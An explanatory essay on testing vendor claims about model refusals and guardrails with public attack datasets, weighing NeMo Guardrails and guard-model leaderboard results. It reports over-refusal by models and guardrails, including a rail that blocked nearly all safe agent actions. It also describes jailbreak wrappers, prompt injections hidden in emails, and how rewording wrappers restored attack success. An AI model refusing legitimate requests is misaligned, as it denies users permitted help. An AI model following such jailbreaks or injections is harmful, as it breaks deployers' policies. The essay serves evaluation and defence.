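# Using public attack datasets to test vendor claims about model steerability and guardrail robustness

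## What vendors claim and how a rejection rate tests it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that sell these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud. Many of them, along with other companies, also sell guardrails, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block or change those that break a policy. Vendors advertise both products with figures for how well they work. Outsiders can check these figures using public attack datasets, which are collections of harmful requests and attack prompts that researchers have published. A tester sends the prompts to the product and measures the rejection rate, which is the share of prompts that the model refuses or the guardrail blocks.

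How much a rejection rate proves depends partly on how the vendor worded the claim. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is already a rejection rate, on prompts that OpenAI chose. AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) that its guardrail helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and image content. Read literally, "up to" sets only a maximum, so a low test score would not contradict the claim, but a score above 88% could. NVIDIA advertises its guardrail software, NeMo Guardrails, with "up to 1.4x improvement in compliance rate", a ratio that a tester can check only by measuring the same system with and without the guardrail.

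### Where a product can reject a request

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level defences, which put filters around an unchanged model. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, is a model-level defence. Most deployed products combine the two kinds, so it helps to follow one message through such a product.

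Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a rented model with a guardrail around it. When a customer sends a message, the guardrail checks it first. It may apply fixed rules or call a guard model (a language model or classifier trained to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe). If the guardrail flags the message as unsafe, the customer gets a stock apology and the message never reaches the main model. Otherwise, the software adds the message to the bank's system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before any user message) and sends both to the model, which may itself refuse. An output check then replaces the model's reply with the stock apology if it finds a breach. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, also describes checks on the model's internal state while it generates a reply.

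An attack gets through only if both layers fail. For a guardrail that inspects the prompt P, Wang and colleagues write the condition for success as

Assess(guardrail, P) = allow  and  JUDGE(R, G) = True

where R is the model's response, G is the attacker's harmful goal, and JUDGE is the judge: the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. For an output check, R takes the place of P in the first half.

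Real products can have more gates than this. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails lists checks on retrieved documents and on the tools the system calls, as well as on inputs and outputs, and some of these checks alter a message instead of blocking it. Other products deliberately leave some text unchecked. The guardrail in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers user inputs and model responses but excludes reasoning content, the text some models write while working out an answer. OpenAI supplements its refusals and classifiers with offline detection of misuse, which a count of rejected prompts cannot measure. It also treats accounts differently if it assesses them as higher-risk, and it might well assess an account that way after receiving several hundred attack prompts from it in an afternoon.

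The same model can therefore behave differently in two products. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with access through the programming interface without those instructions. Tests run through the interface therefore don't measure how the model behaves on the chat site.

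### Three claims and what would refute them

Marketing tends to present several claims together. In a developer post on its "AI safety recipe", NVIDIA says that further training improved a model's content safety by 6% and its security resilience by 7%, and that NeMo Guardrails provides continuing protection against prompt injection, jailbreak attempts and compliance violations. These claims need different tests, though a buyer could read them as a single assurance that the system is safe.

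A vendor's claim that its model refuses harmful requests is about the model with no guardrail in front of it. If the vendor says the model always refuses, a tester can disprove that by getting the model itself to give real help, just once, with something the vendor's policy forbids. Vendors seldom promise that much, though. To test a stated percentage, the tester has to measure the refusal rate on enough comparable prompts to rule out luck.

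Steerability is how far a deployer can set a model's behaviour by instruction and have it hold, even when a user pushes against it. It can fail without harming anyone, as when the bank's system prompt limits the assistant to questions about accounts but a customer talks it into writing a sonnet. Sending the assistant five hundred requests about weapons and fraud would never reveal this failure, since the model may refuse them all for reasons unrelated to the bank's instruction. The test needs a system prompt containing a rule and user messages that press against it, such as those in the public dataset Tensor Trust, and a reply that breaks the rule refutes the vendor's claim.

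If a guardrail labels an attack safe, that counts against the claim that it catches attacks, even if the model behind it then refuses. The tester needs to see the guardrail's own label for each prompt, because a blocked message and a refused one can look alike in the final reply.

Developers test these behaviours separately in their own models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying text against a policy, has separate evaluations for disallowed content, jailbreaks and "instruction hierarchy", meaning whose instructions a model puts first when they conflict.

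### What the test prompts are

The prompts also vary. A plain harmful request asks directly for something the model is meant to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply with such a request, often by adding a role for the model to play or a string of characters found by automated search. A prompt injection is text meant to replace the deployer's instructions with the attacker's, sometimes only to get the model to disclose its system prompt. Harmless look-alikes share words or a topic with harmful requests but should be answered.

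*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) stores plain and wrapped prompts separately. Its dataset holds 100 harmful goals in plain language. A second repository holds the wrapped prompts that particular attack methods produced from those goals, along with the response to each prompt and the number of queries the attack used. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, similarly separates its published list of harmful behaviours from the 18 attack methods that turn them into test prompts. "Tested on HarmBench" may therefore mean that someone entered the listed behaviours unchanged, which is usually a much easier test to pass, or that someone ran an optimised attack for every item.

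Vendors also divide guardrails by function. NVIDIA documents content safety, jailbreak protection and topic control separately, and a customer can run one without the others. It would be unfair to fault a jailbreak detector for allowing a rude request that contains no jailbreak attempt.

The mix of prompts in a test can affect how many a defence catches. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), an IBM Research benchmark of 15 defences, pools plain harmful questions, wrapped jailbreaks and "ignore your instructions" injections under the single heading "jailbreak". Protect AI's detector, designed for prompt injection, caught 21.7% of the malicious prompts in the main test set. OpenAI's moderation service, which sorts text into categories of harmful content, caught 17.1%. Scope probably explains part of the shortfall, since neither product is designed to catch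 everything in the pool. It can hardly be the whole explanation for Protect AI, whose detector was trained on jailbreaks as well as injections.

### Counting the results

Four rates recur in this field, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a tester sends 200 attack prompts and 200 harmless ones to a model alone, to the same model behind a guardrail, and to a product that rejects everything.

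| | Model alone | Model with guardrail | Product that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts sent | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Guardrail blocks | none present | 120 | 200 |
| Model refuses | 130 | 48 | 0 |
| Model answers, without real help | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Model answers harmfully | 50 | 24 | 0 |
| **Rejection rate** | 65% | 84% | 100% |
| **Pass-guardrail rate (PGR)** | does not apply | 40% | 0% |
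| **Attack success rate (ASR)** | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts sent | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts rejected | 6 | 18 | 200 |
| **False positive rate (FPR)** | 3% | 9% | 100% |

The rejection rate adds the guardrail's blocks to the model's refusals and divides by the attacks sent: (120 + 48) / 200 = 84% in the middle column. The PGR is the share of attack prompts the guardrail lets through, whatever the model then does, here 80 of 200. The ASR is the share of attack goals that the judge finds achieved, here 24 of 200. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a behaviour y and N test prompts x₁ to x_N as

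ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response to a prompt and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the response carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

One minus the rejection rate is 16% in the middle column, and the ASR is 12%. The gap consists of eight answers that were neither refusals nor any use to an attacker. Such answers are common enough that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a scoring rule around them:

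score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. An incoherent answer therefore scores zero, as a refusal does. A test that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack makes the product look worse than it is, by an amount that depends on the judge.

The left-hand column is the baseline, which shows how the same system handled the same prompts without the guardrail. Adding the guardrail raised the rejection rate by only 19 percentage points, from 65% to 84%, because the model would have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway. Without the baseline, a reader might credit the guardrail with all 120 blocks.

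The FPR is the share of harmless prompts that the system wrongly rejects. Wang and colleagues, however, count only the guardrail's rejections. If the guardrail accounts for 14 of the 18 wrong rejections in the middle column, its own FPR is 7%, but the customer experiences the whole system's rate of 9%.

### Over-refusal

The right-hand column shows a perfect record against attacks, but a one-line program that answers every message with an apology would get the same result. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that refuses everything as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". A milder and more common form of this fault is over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it could have answered safely and helpfully.

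Röttger and colleagues measured over-refusal with 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. They added 200 unsafe questions, most of them a small edit away from a safe one, to identify models that comply with everything. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. A small model from the French company Mistral refused only 0.8% of the safe questions without a system prompt, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. A protective system prompt made it safer but raised full refusals of safe questions to 9.6%. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are not current, but they show that a system prompt that helps a model reject attacks can also make it reject legitimate requests. Testers also need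 to decide in advance whether to count partial refusals, since Llama 2's over-refusal rate with its original system prompt is 38% without them and nearly 60% with them.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, found the same trade-off across 32 models. The rank correlation between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones was 0.89, so ranking the models on attack prompts alone would have put many of the most over-cautious ones near the top. An attack rejection rate is therefore incomplete without an FPR. The trade-off is not inevitable. Within most model families, newer versions over-refused less than their predecessors, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 combines high rates of harmless responses with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. But in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding cases the model refuses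 malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also over-refuses more.

### The main public datasets

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 alongside an automated jailbreak method, is the oldest attack set in common use. The table compares it with the others.

| Dataset | Published by | Size | One item | Built to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Zou and colleagues | 520 | A plain harmful request written by a language model | Whether an automated attack makes models comply |
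| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | 510 (400 text, 110 with an image) | A harmful behaviour, sometimes with background text or a picture | Attack methods and defences against each other |
| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues | 100 harmful, 100 benign | A harmful goal with a benign partner on the same topic | Jailbreaks and defences, with a check on refusals |
| StrongREJECT | Souly and colleagues | 313 | A specific forbidden question with a checkable answer | How useful a jailbroken answer is |
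| XSTest | Röttger and colleagues | 250 safe, 200 unsafe | A one-sentence question | Over-refusal |
| OR-Bench | Cui and colleagues | 80,000 safe (about 1,000 of them hard), 600 toxic | A harmful request rewritten until harmless | Over-refusal on a large scale |

Some of these sets cover less than their size suggests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520, so a model that has learned to refuse that one topic earns nearly 5% of the score. The sets also overlap, so good results on all four amount to less than four independent confirmations. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and a tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench.

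HarmBench is the most mixed. Of its text behaviours, 200 are ordinary stand-alone requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a context, such as a profile of the person the request concerns. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that the contextual kind substantially raises jailbreak success. If a vendor quotes a rejection rate for only the stand-alone requests, that rate probably covers the easier part of the dataset.

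Scores also depend on how the test prompts were chosen. Souly and colleagues kept only questions that the leading models of the time already refused, so a high refusal rate on the unwrapped questions is unremarkable. The set is more useful for testing whether a model still refuses when a jailbreak is wrapped around them. The hard subset of OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, consists of safe prompts that several leading models had rejected, so over-refusal rates on it are high by design and do not estimate how often ordinary customers meet a refusal. They built the subset as a quick test for recent models, which often over-refuse less than older ones on the full set of 80,000 prompts. They report that XSTest had already become too easy for such models, with Llama 3 70B answering nearly all of its safe questions properly. Language models sorted the OR-Bench prompts, so the labels are imperfect,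 but Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that passed as safe are toxic.

People still cite scores on all these sets as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects that the sets measure different things. For example, XSTest's safe prompts measure over-refusal, and a model can score perfectly on them while answering every harmful request. JailbreakBench comes closest to measuring both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in one dataset. Its harmful item about a fraudulent charity, for instance, has a benign partner that asks about businesses that misused donations, so a filter that reacts only to the topic will fail on one of the two. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the benign partners are borderline and that vendors might disagree about whether to refuse them.

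## NeMo Guardrails: NVIDIA's figures and the outside tests

NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails as an open-source toolkit, so anyone can download and test it. But it is awkward to test because it blocks nothing until a customer chooses which checks to run and which models will run them. Two testers can therefore get very different results without either making a mistake. Two tests from 2026 measured false positive rates of 0% and 98.4%.

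### How the toolkit works

In the public code repository for *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA calls the individual checks "rails". One rail might keep a model from discussing politics, and another might make it follow a fixed path through a conversation.

A deployer sets up the rails in a folder of text files. The main file names the models and lists the rails for incoming messages separately from those for outgoing replies. A second file holds the rails' prompts. The fullest example in NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, a post on the company's developer site, puts three checks in front of its main model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A content-safety model with 8 billion parameters compares each message with a list of unsafe categories, such as violence and illegal weapons. Another model of the same size decides whether the message is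 on topic, and a small classifier looks for jailbreaks. The content-safety model then checks the reply too. Deployers can change what this model blocks by editing the list of categories.

A deployer does not have to use specialised guard models. In a "self-check" rail, the software sends the message to a general-purpose language model with a question about whether it breaks the policy. The deployer can rewrite the question, and the result depends on its wording and on the model. For scripted conversations, NVIDIA supplies a small programming language, Colang, in which the deployer specifies what the bot does at each turn.

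Two teams can therefore both report a test of NeMo Guardrails while having run hardly any of the same parts.

### NVIDIA's own evaluation

NVIDIA's post reports results for the ABC bot, a demonstration chatbot that answers employees' questions from company documents. The company compiled 215 interactions for it, about a tenth of them multi-turn, and labelled each with the expected behaviour, such as a refusal. A language model judged the results. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Configuration*, the model receives the policy, the conversation and the expected behaviour, and answers "Yes" or "No" on whether the bot's last reply complied.

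NVIDIA ran the set four times, adding one kind of check at each step. The first run was the baseline, with a system prompt and the company documents but no guardrail.

| Checks switched on | "Policy violations detected" | Gain over the row above | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.01% | | 0.91 s |
| Content moderation | 83.0% | 8.0 points | 1.29 s |
| Content moderation and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 6.1 points | 1.36 s |
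| Content moderation, jailbreak detection and topic control | 98.9% | 9.8 points | 1.44 s |

The largest gain came from topic control, which keeps an assistant for company matters from discussing anything else and has little to do with attacks. Jailbreak detection, the check most readers would associate with robustness, added the least. Each check's measured gain also depends on the order in which the checks were added. For example, a question about building a bomb is both unsafe and off topic, so more than one check could block it. NVIDIA switched topic control on last, so it could gain only from interactions that the other checks had failed on. If it had come first, its share of the improvement might well have been larger.

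Nearly everything in HarmBench, a public attack dataset, is off topic for an assistant that answers questions about an employee handbook. The fourth configuration would probably reject almost all of it, so the tester would learn very little about the content and jailbreak checks.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. NVIDIA heads the column "policy violations detected", but elsewhere in the post it calls the same kind of result a compliance rate. The 75.01% comes from a test with no guardrail running to detect violations, so it is presumably the share of cases in which the model behaved as the policy required. That fits NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology*, which defines the compliance rate as something similar to accuracy, counting both the unsafe messages the system correctly blocked and the safe ones it correctly let through.

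None of the four rates corresponds to a whole number of interactions out of 215. For the baseline, 161 compliant interactions would give 74.9% and 162 would give 75.3%. For the full configuration, 212 would give 98.6% and 213 would give 99.1%. The likeliest explanation lies in how NVIDIA combines policies:

general compliance rate = Σ wₚ × (compliant interactions under policy p / interactions to which p applies)

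Here wₚ is the weight of policy p. Some of the ABC bot's policies apply to every interaction and others only to a few, so one interaction can count several times. NVIDIA's documentation advises users to look at the rate for each policy, but the post contains neither those rates nor the weights, so readers can't work out how many interactions the full system got wrong or what kind they were.

The post gives no false positive rate either. If the set includes ordinary questions about company policy, wrong refusals lower the compliance rate, so 98.9% leaves room for few of them overall. The false positive rate could still be noticeable. Suppose 30 of the 215 interactions were harmless and the bot wrongly refused two of them but handled everything else properly. Its compliance rate would be 99.1%, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. The ABC bot could easily make this mistake with employees' questions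 about harassment at work. Under its policy it should answer them, but harassment is also one of the unsafe categories in the content-safety prompt. In its documentation, NVIDIA tells users who want precision or recall, which would separate false positives from false negatives, to compute them with other tools.

NVIDIA describes the overall gain as "a noticeable improvement of 33%". The score rose from 75.01% to 98.9%, which is 23.9 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 32%. The failure rate fell from about 25% to 1.1%, a bigger improvement than 33% implies, and that would be excellent if it held up on a customer's own traffic. But NVIDIA built the bot, assembled the interactions and chose the configurations, and it did not name the judge model or report how often the judge agreed with people. NVIDIA itself advises running the judge several times and having people check the cases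 where it is inconsistent.

### The product page's "1.4x"

The "up to 1.4x" improvement on NVIDIA's product page can't come from the four runs in the table, because multiplying the baseline of 75.01% by 1.4 would give a compliance rate of 105%. A 1.4-fold gain requires a baseline of 71.4% or lower. The page refers to five guardrails, while NVIDIA's post covers three kinds of check, so the figure may come from a different experiment. The page's chart heading also reads "over 1.4X", which makes 1.4 the minimum improvement instead of the maximum.

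The note under the chart describes the further training of a small Llama 3 model with NeMo Customizer, another NVIDIA product, in comparison with "leading market alternatives". It looks like a caption for a different chart. A buyer can't tell from the page which model, prompts or judge produced the figure.

The page promises this gain at a cost of half a second, which does agree with the table: latency rose by 0.53 seconds between the first run and the last. That figure may be a calculation, since "average expected latency" is among the results that the evaluation tool displays. NVIDIA computes the expected latency of each model call as

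fixed time + prompt tokens × time per prompt token + reply tokens × time per reply token

where tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes. This makes runs easy to compare, because network delays and busy servers don't affect the result. A customer's users would experience both.

### An early outside test, and the detector that came later

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested an early version of NeMo Guardrails on jailbreaks that people had shared online. Between December 2022 and December 2023 they gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Three people who independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. The collection is known as JailbreakHub, after the framework the researchers built to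 gather and test the prompts.

Many of these jailbreaks are reusable wrappers, to which an attacker can add any question. To test them, Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts and took five from each of the 11 largest groups, which gave 55 wrappers. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and then reviewed the questions by hand. They put every question in every wrapper and sent each combination five times:

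13 subjects × 30 questions × 55 wrappers × 5 repeats = 107,250 samples

The total is less varied than it sounds, since it comes from 390 questions and 55 jailbreak wrappers. The questions cover malware and fraud, but also legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which many models discuss freely. Without a wrapper, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 41.0% of all the questions and 96.7% of those on lobbying. With the wrappers, the average attack success rate rose to 68.5%.

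Shen and colleagues then added three external safeguards, one at a time. NeMo's jailbreak check cut the average ASR by 0.019, so it stopped fewer than three in every hundred attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI's moderation service cut it by 0.091, and a moderation model from the company Together cut it by 0.030. On the most effective wrapper, OpenAI's service cut the ASR by 0.431 and NeMo's check by 0.024.

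The researchers suspect that limited training data held all three safeguards back, but there is a simpler explanation for NeMo. Its check asked a language model whether the message broke the usage policy, and the researchers used the same version of GPT-3.5 that the wrappers had already jailbroken. The check cut the ASR by 0.018 on the bare questions, almost as much as on the wrapped ones, so it seems to have caught a few questions for their content and added next to no protection against the jailbreaks themselves. Even this small reduction is uncertain, because the ASR on questions about pornography rose by 0.004 with the check in place. A filter can only remove answers, so that rise presumably reflects variation between runs.

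OpenAI's own changes to the model had a far larger effect. Shen and colleagues ran the same wrappers on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | ASR, bare questions | ASR, same questions in the 55 wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 |

By November, the model was about four times as likely to answer a restricted question asked directly as one wrapped in a known jailbreak. It had not become stricter about the questions themselves. When the researchers put harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, into wrappers that had stopped working, GPT-3.5 refused those too. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the wrappers. Rewording the same wrappers brought the average ASR back up to between 0.27 and 0.39.

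These models are long out of date, but the figures are still a useful control. A vendor can raise its rejection rate on a public dataset by tuning a product to recognise the dataset's jailbreak wrappers. This stops people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it makes a high score on old wrappers weak evidence about new ones. A tester can check for this by sending a few harmless questions in the same wrappers and seeing whether the product rejects them.

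NVIDIA has since built a dedicated detector, NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, and chose JailbreakHub to evaluate it. According to the model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, an embedding model turns the prompt into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A random forest, which combines the results of multiple decision trees, then labels the prompt as a jailbreak attempt or not. The example configuration in NVIDIA's evaluation appears to use this detector. NVIDIA reports that the detector missed 4.35% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and wrongly flagged 0.42% of the other prompts.

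If NVIDIA used the whole collection, those rates mean the detector missed about 61 of 1,405 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 58 of 13,735 ordinary prompts. NVIDIA also writes in the card that each kind of error affects "less than 1% of evaluated examples". That is correct as a share of all 15,140 prompts, but a buyer could easily mistake it for the share of jailbreaks missed, which is about 4.3%. Few of the detector's alarms would be false on JailbreakHub, where 9% of the prompts are jailbreaks. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about four in five alarms would be false at the same error rates.

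The card lists three public collections as sources of training data. One is AdvBench, whose plain harmful requests NVIDIA counts as jailbreak attempts, so running AdvBench against the detector would test it on its own training prompts. JailbreakHub is not on the list, but its contents had circulated on public websites, and the other two training sets also contain published jailbreaks. NVIDIA says it removed duplicates within the training data but doesn't say whether it removed prompts that also appear in JailbreakHub. If test prompts or close copies of them were in the training data, this contamination would make the 4.35% look better than the detector's performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

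Shen and colleagues counted harmful answers from the whole system, while NVIDIA counted labels on prompts, so the 0.019 reduction in ASR from 2023 cannot be compared directly with the detector's 96% catch rate. Still, a check that detected most of these wrappers would have cut the ASR by much more than 0.019, so the old result is poor evidence about a deployment that uses the new detector.

### A test on agents' commands

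Yang (2026) reported the false positive rate of 98.4% in *AgentTrust*. AgentTrust is Yang's own product, which inspects each action an AI agent is about to take on a computer, such as deleting a file or sending data to a server, and returns a verdict. Yang compared it with several alternatives on 630 scenarios, of which 188 were labelled "allow", 98 "warn" and 344 "block".

Yang tested NeMo Guardrails using its self-check rail, with a custom prompt Yang wrote to ask whether the proposed action was safe. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered the prompt. Yang also gave the scenarios to DeepSeek-V3 directly, without NeMo. The first row below shows what a program that blocks everything would score, calculated from the mix of labels.

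| System | Correct verdicts | Safe actions flagged (FPR) | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that blocks everything | 54.6% | 100% | 0% |
| NeMo self-check rail with DeepSeek-V3 | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 asked directly | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |

NeMo's row is almost identical to the first. Its FPR of 98.4% means it let through three of the 188 safe actions. With the 344 dangerous ones it blocked, that makes 347 correct verdicts out of 630, or 55.1%. It apparently got none of the "warn" scenarios right, as expected if the rail could answer only safe or unsafe. A rail of that kind could have scored at most 84.4%. On a separate set of 300 scenarios, NeMo's FPR was similar, at 96.2%.

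Yang blames this on the design of NeMo's input rails rather than on tuning, because NVIDIA made them for moderating chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. The results in the table suggest a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 3.2% of the safe actions when Yang asked it directly and 98.4% when the question went through the rail. The model could evidently tell safe actions from dangerous ones, so the problem was in the prompt or in the way the software read the answers. The prompt for the direct test told DeepSeek-V3 that standard development tasks are safe, which must have helped. Software that treats any answer it can't interpret as "unsafe" would also block nearly everything.

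The comparison favours AgentTrust in other ways, most of which Yang discloses. When one of the 630 scenarios exposed a gap in AgentTrust's rules, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test, whereas NeMo had one custom prompt. Yang also offers commercial licences for AgentTrust. AgentTrust missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either NeMo or DeepSeek-V3 on its own, although Yang writes that it leads on every measure.

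These results have little bearing on NVIDIA's claims about jailbreaks, because the test items were computer commands and Yang had adapted the rail for a new purpose. They are more useful as a real example of over-refusal, since this configuration caught every dangerous action but would have left an agent hardly able to do anything.

### A test on requests and emails

The 0% false positive rate comes from a comparison that the blogger zihaoliu ran in March 2026 and reported in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*. The comparison tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three set-ups: with only a carefully written system prompt, with NeMo Guardrails, and with Guardrails AI, a rival library that made the model return its answers in a fixed format. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the responses.

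Claude with only its system prompt blocked 108 of 110 plain harmful requests, mostly from HarmBench and a similar public set. Adding any one of the guardrail libraries raised the count to 110, so NeMo accounted for at most two of the blocks.

The results were different for prompt injections hidden in emails, which came from LLMail-Inject, a public collection of attacks on an email assistant. With the system prompt alone, 28.9% of them succeeded. With Guardrails AI the rate was no better, at 31.0%, which makes sense for a tool that checks the form of an answer and not its content. With NeMo the rate fell to 10.5%. The blogger credits NeMo's comparison of messages with known safe conversations. But in this configuration NeMo also used a language model to check every input and output, and the test didn't measure the two separately.

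The post's prompt counts are inconsistent. It describes 500 prompts per set-up, split evenly between attacks and harmless questions, but also lists 110 direct requests, 250 injections and 250 harmless questions, which add up to 610. If the even split is right, there were about 140 injections, and NeMo stopped roughly 26 that would otherwise have worked. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The results are also somewhat uncertain because 8% to 14% of the verdicts from the judge, GPT-5, had low reported confidence.

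NeMo wrongly blocked none of the 241 harmless questions that the blogger was able to evaluate, against six for Guardrails AI. The questions were XSTest-style traps, such as how to kill a "zombie process" on a computer. NeMo's result is less surprising because the blogger's self-check prompts explicitly told the checking model to allow factual questions and words with a second, harmless meaning. It shows that a deployer can remove a particular kind of over-refusal with a suitable prompt, but not how often NeMo would block other kinds of harmless message.

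The protection increased token use by about 65% per request. The median delay was 443 milliseconds, close to NVIDIA's figure of half a second, but response times varied so much that the blogger couldn't statistically distinguish the delay from zero.

### Why the results differ, and NVIDIA's best reply

Some of the disagreement arises because older tests covered older software. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested a different check from the detector NVIDIA offers now. Even for recent tests, the version is hard to identify. Yang's instructions specify release 0.10 or later, and NVIDIA's repository has listed releases up to 0.21.0.

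The test results also depend on the model behind the guardrail. GPT-3.5 complied with more than two-thirds of the wrapped questions, so a good check could have caught many failures, but the one in use caught almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly every direct request by itself, so the guardrail's quality could have made almost no difference to the total on those prompts.

Neither explanation accounts for the gap between 0% and 98.4%. Both tests date from 2026 and used self-check prompts that the testers wrote. They used different checking models, one to judge questions and the other to judge computer commands. Most importantly, one prompt explained which suspicious-looking messages were acceptable, while the other apparently didn't make that clear. A few sentences of instruction may have affected the results more than anything in NVIDIA's code.

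The testers' interests also matter. NVIDIA sells the software it evaluated, and Yang was comparing it with a competing product. The blogger had predicted that guardrails might not be worth their cost and that NeMo would block too many harmless questions, but reported that the second prediction was wrong. That makes the favourable result somewhat more credible, although one person ran the experiment on one model.

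NVIDIA's best reply to the poor results is that they came from default or improvised configurations rather than tuned deployments. In its documentation, NVIDIA consistently treats the configuration as the thing to evaluate, and advises customers to have experts define the policies, use real data where they can and compare several configurations with a baseline. Red Hat, which helps develop and support the toolkit, takes the same approach. Geada's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) shows developers how to build and test prompt-injection checks on their own machines. NVIDIA's reply is convincing against Yang's test, since DeepSeek-V3 did much better with a different prompt. It is weaker against Shen and colleagues, who ran the official jailbreak check, though they chose a poor model to run it.

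The same reply limits what NVIDIA can claim. The company measured its 98.9% on one configuration, fitted to one demonstration bot, using interactions it had assembled itself. A bank that installs the toolkit cannot assume it will get the same score, and has to test its own configuration on both attacks and harmless messages from its own customers.

JailbreakDetect is the exception because it is a trained classifier with published error rates and doesn't need a prompt written by the customer. If it missed 30% of a new set of English-language jailbreaks, NVIDIA could not blame a badly written configuration.

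## Guard models on published prompts and on newly written ones

IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that models from IBM's Granite Guardian family hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a public benchmark for guard models. Another organisation compiled the ranking, which usually makes it better evidence than a vendor's own test. But most of the benchmark's datasets were already public, so vendors may have trained on some of the test prompts.

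### IBM's places on the leaderboard

Two researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new. The guard model has to label each item safe or unsafe. The leaderboard covers more than 30,000 English prompts, more than 33,000 English conversations in which the model's response may be unsafe, and more than 30,000 prompts each in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags):

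F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IBM gives these F1 scores as percentages, so a buyer could mistake them for the share of items labelled correctly. If half the items in a test were unsafe, a program that flagged everything would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 67%, about four points below the lowest score on the leaderboard (70.8%).

IBM's statement is accurate. Its best model scores 86.4, against 82.2 for NVIDIA's best and 78.3 for Meta's. But the leaderboard lists only 15 models, and six are versions of Granite Guardian. Two strong competitors, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, are missing. The mix of languages also affects the ranking, because the overall score is an unweighted average of six columns, four of them for languages other than English. MD-Judge, a guard model from academic researchers, ranks eleventh overall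 but would rank fifth on the two English columns.

IBM Research also says the benchmark measures how well guards detect jailbreak attempts and "hallucinated" content (statements a model has made up). The leaderboard mentions only safe and unsafe prompts and responses, so it is weak evidence for any claim about hallucinations.

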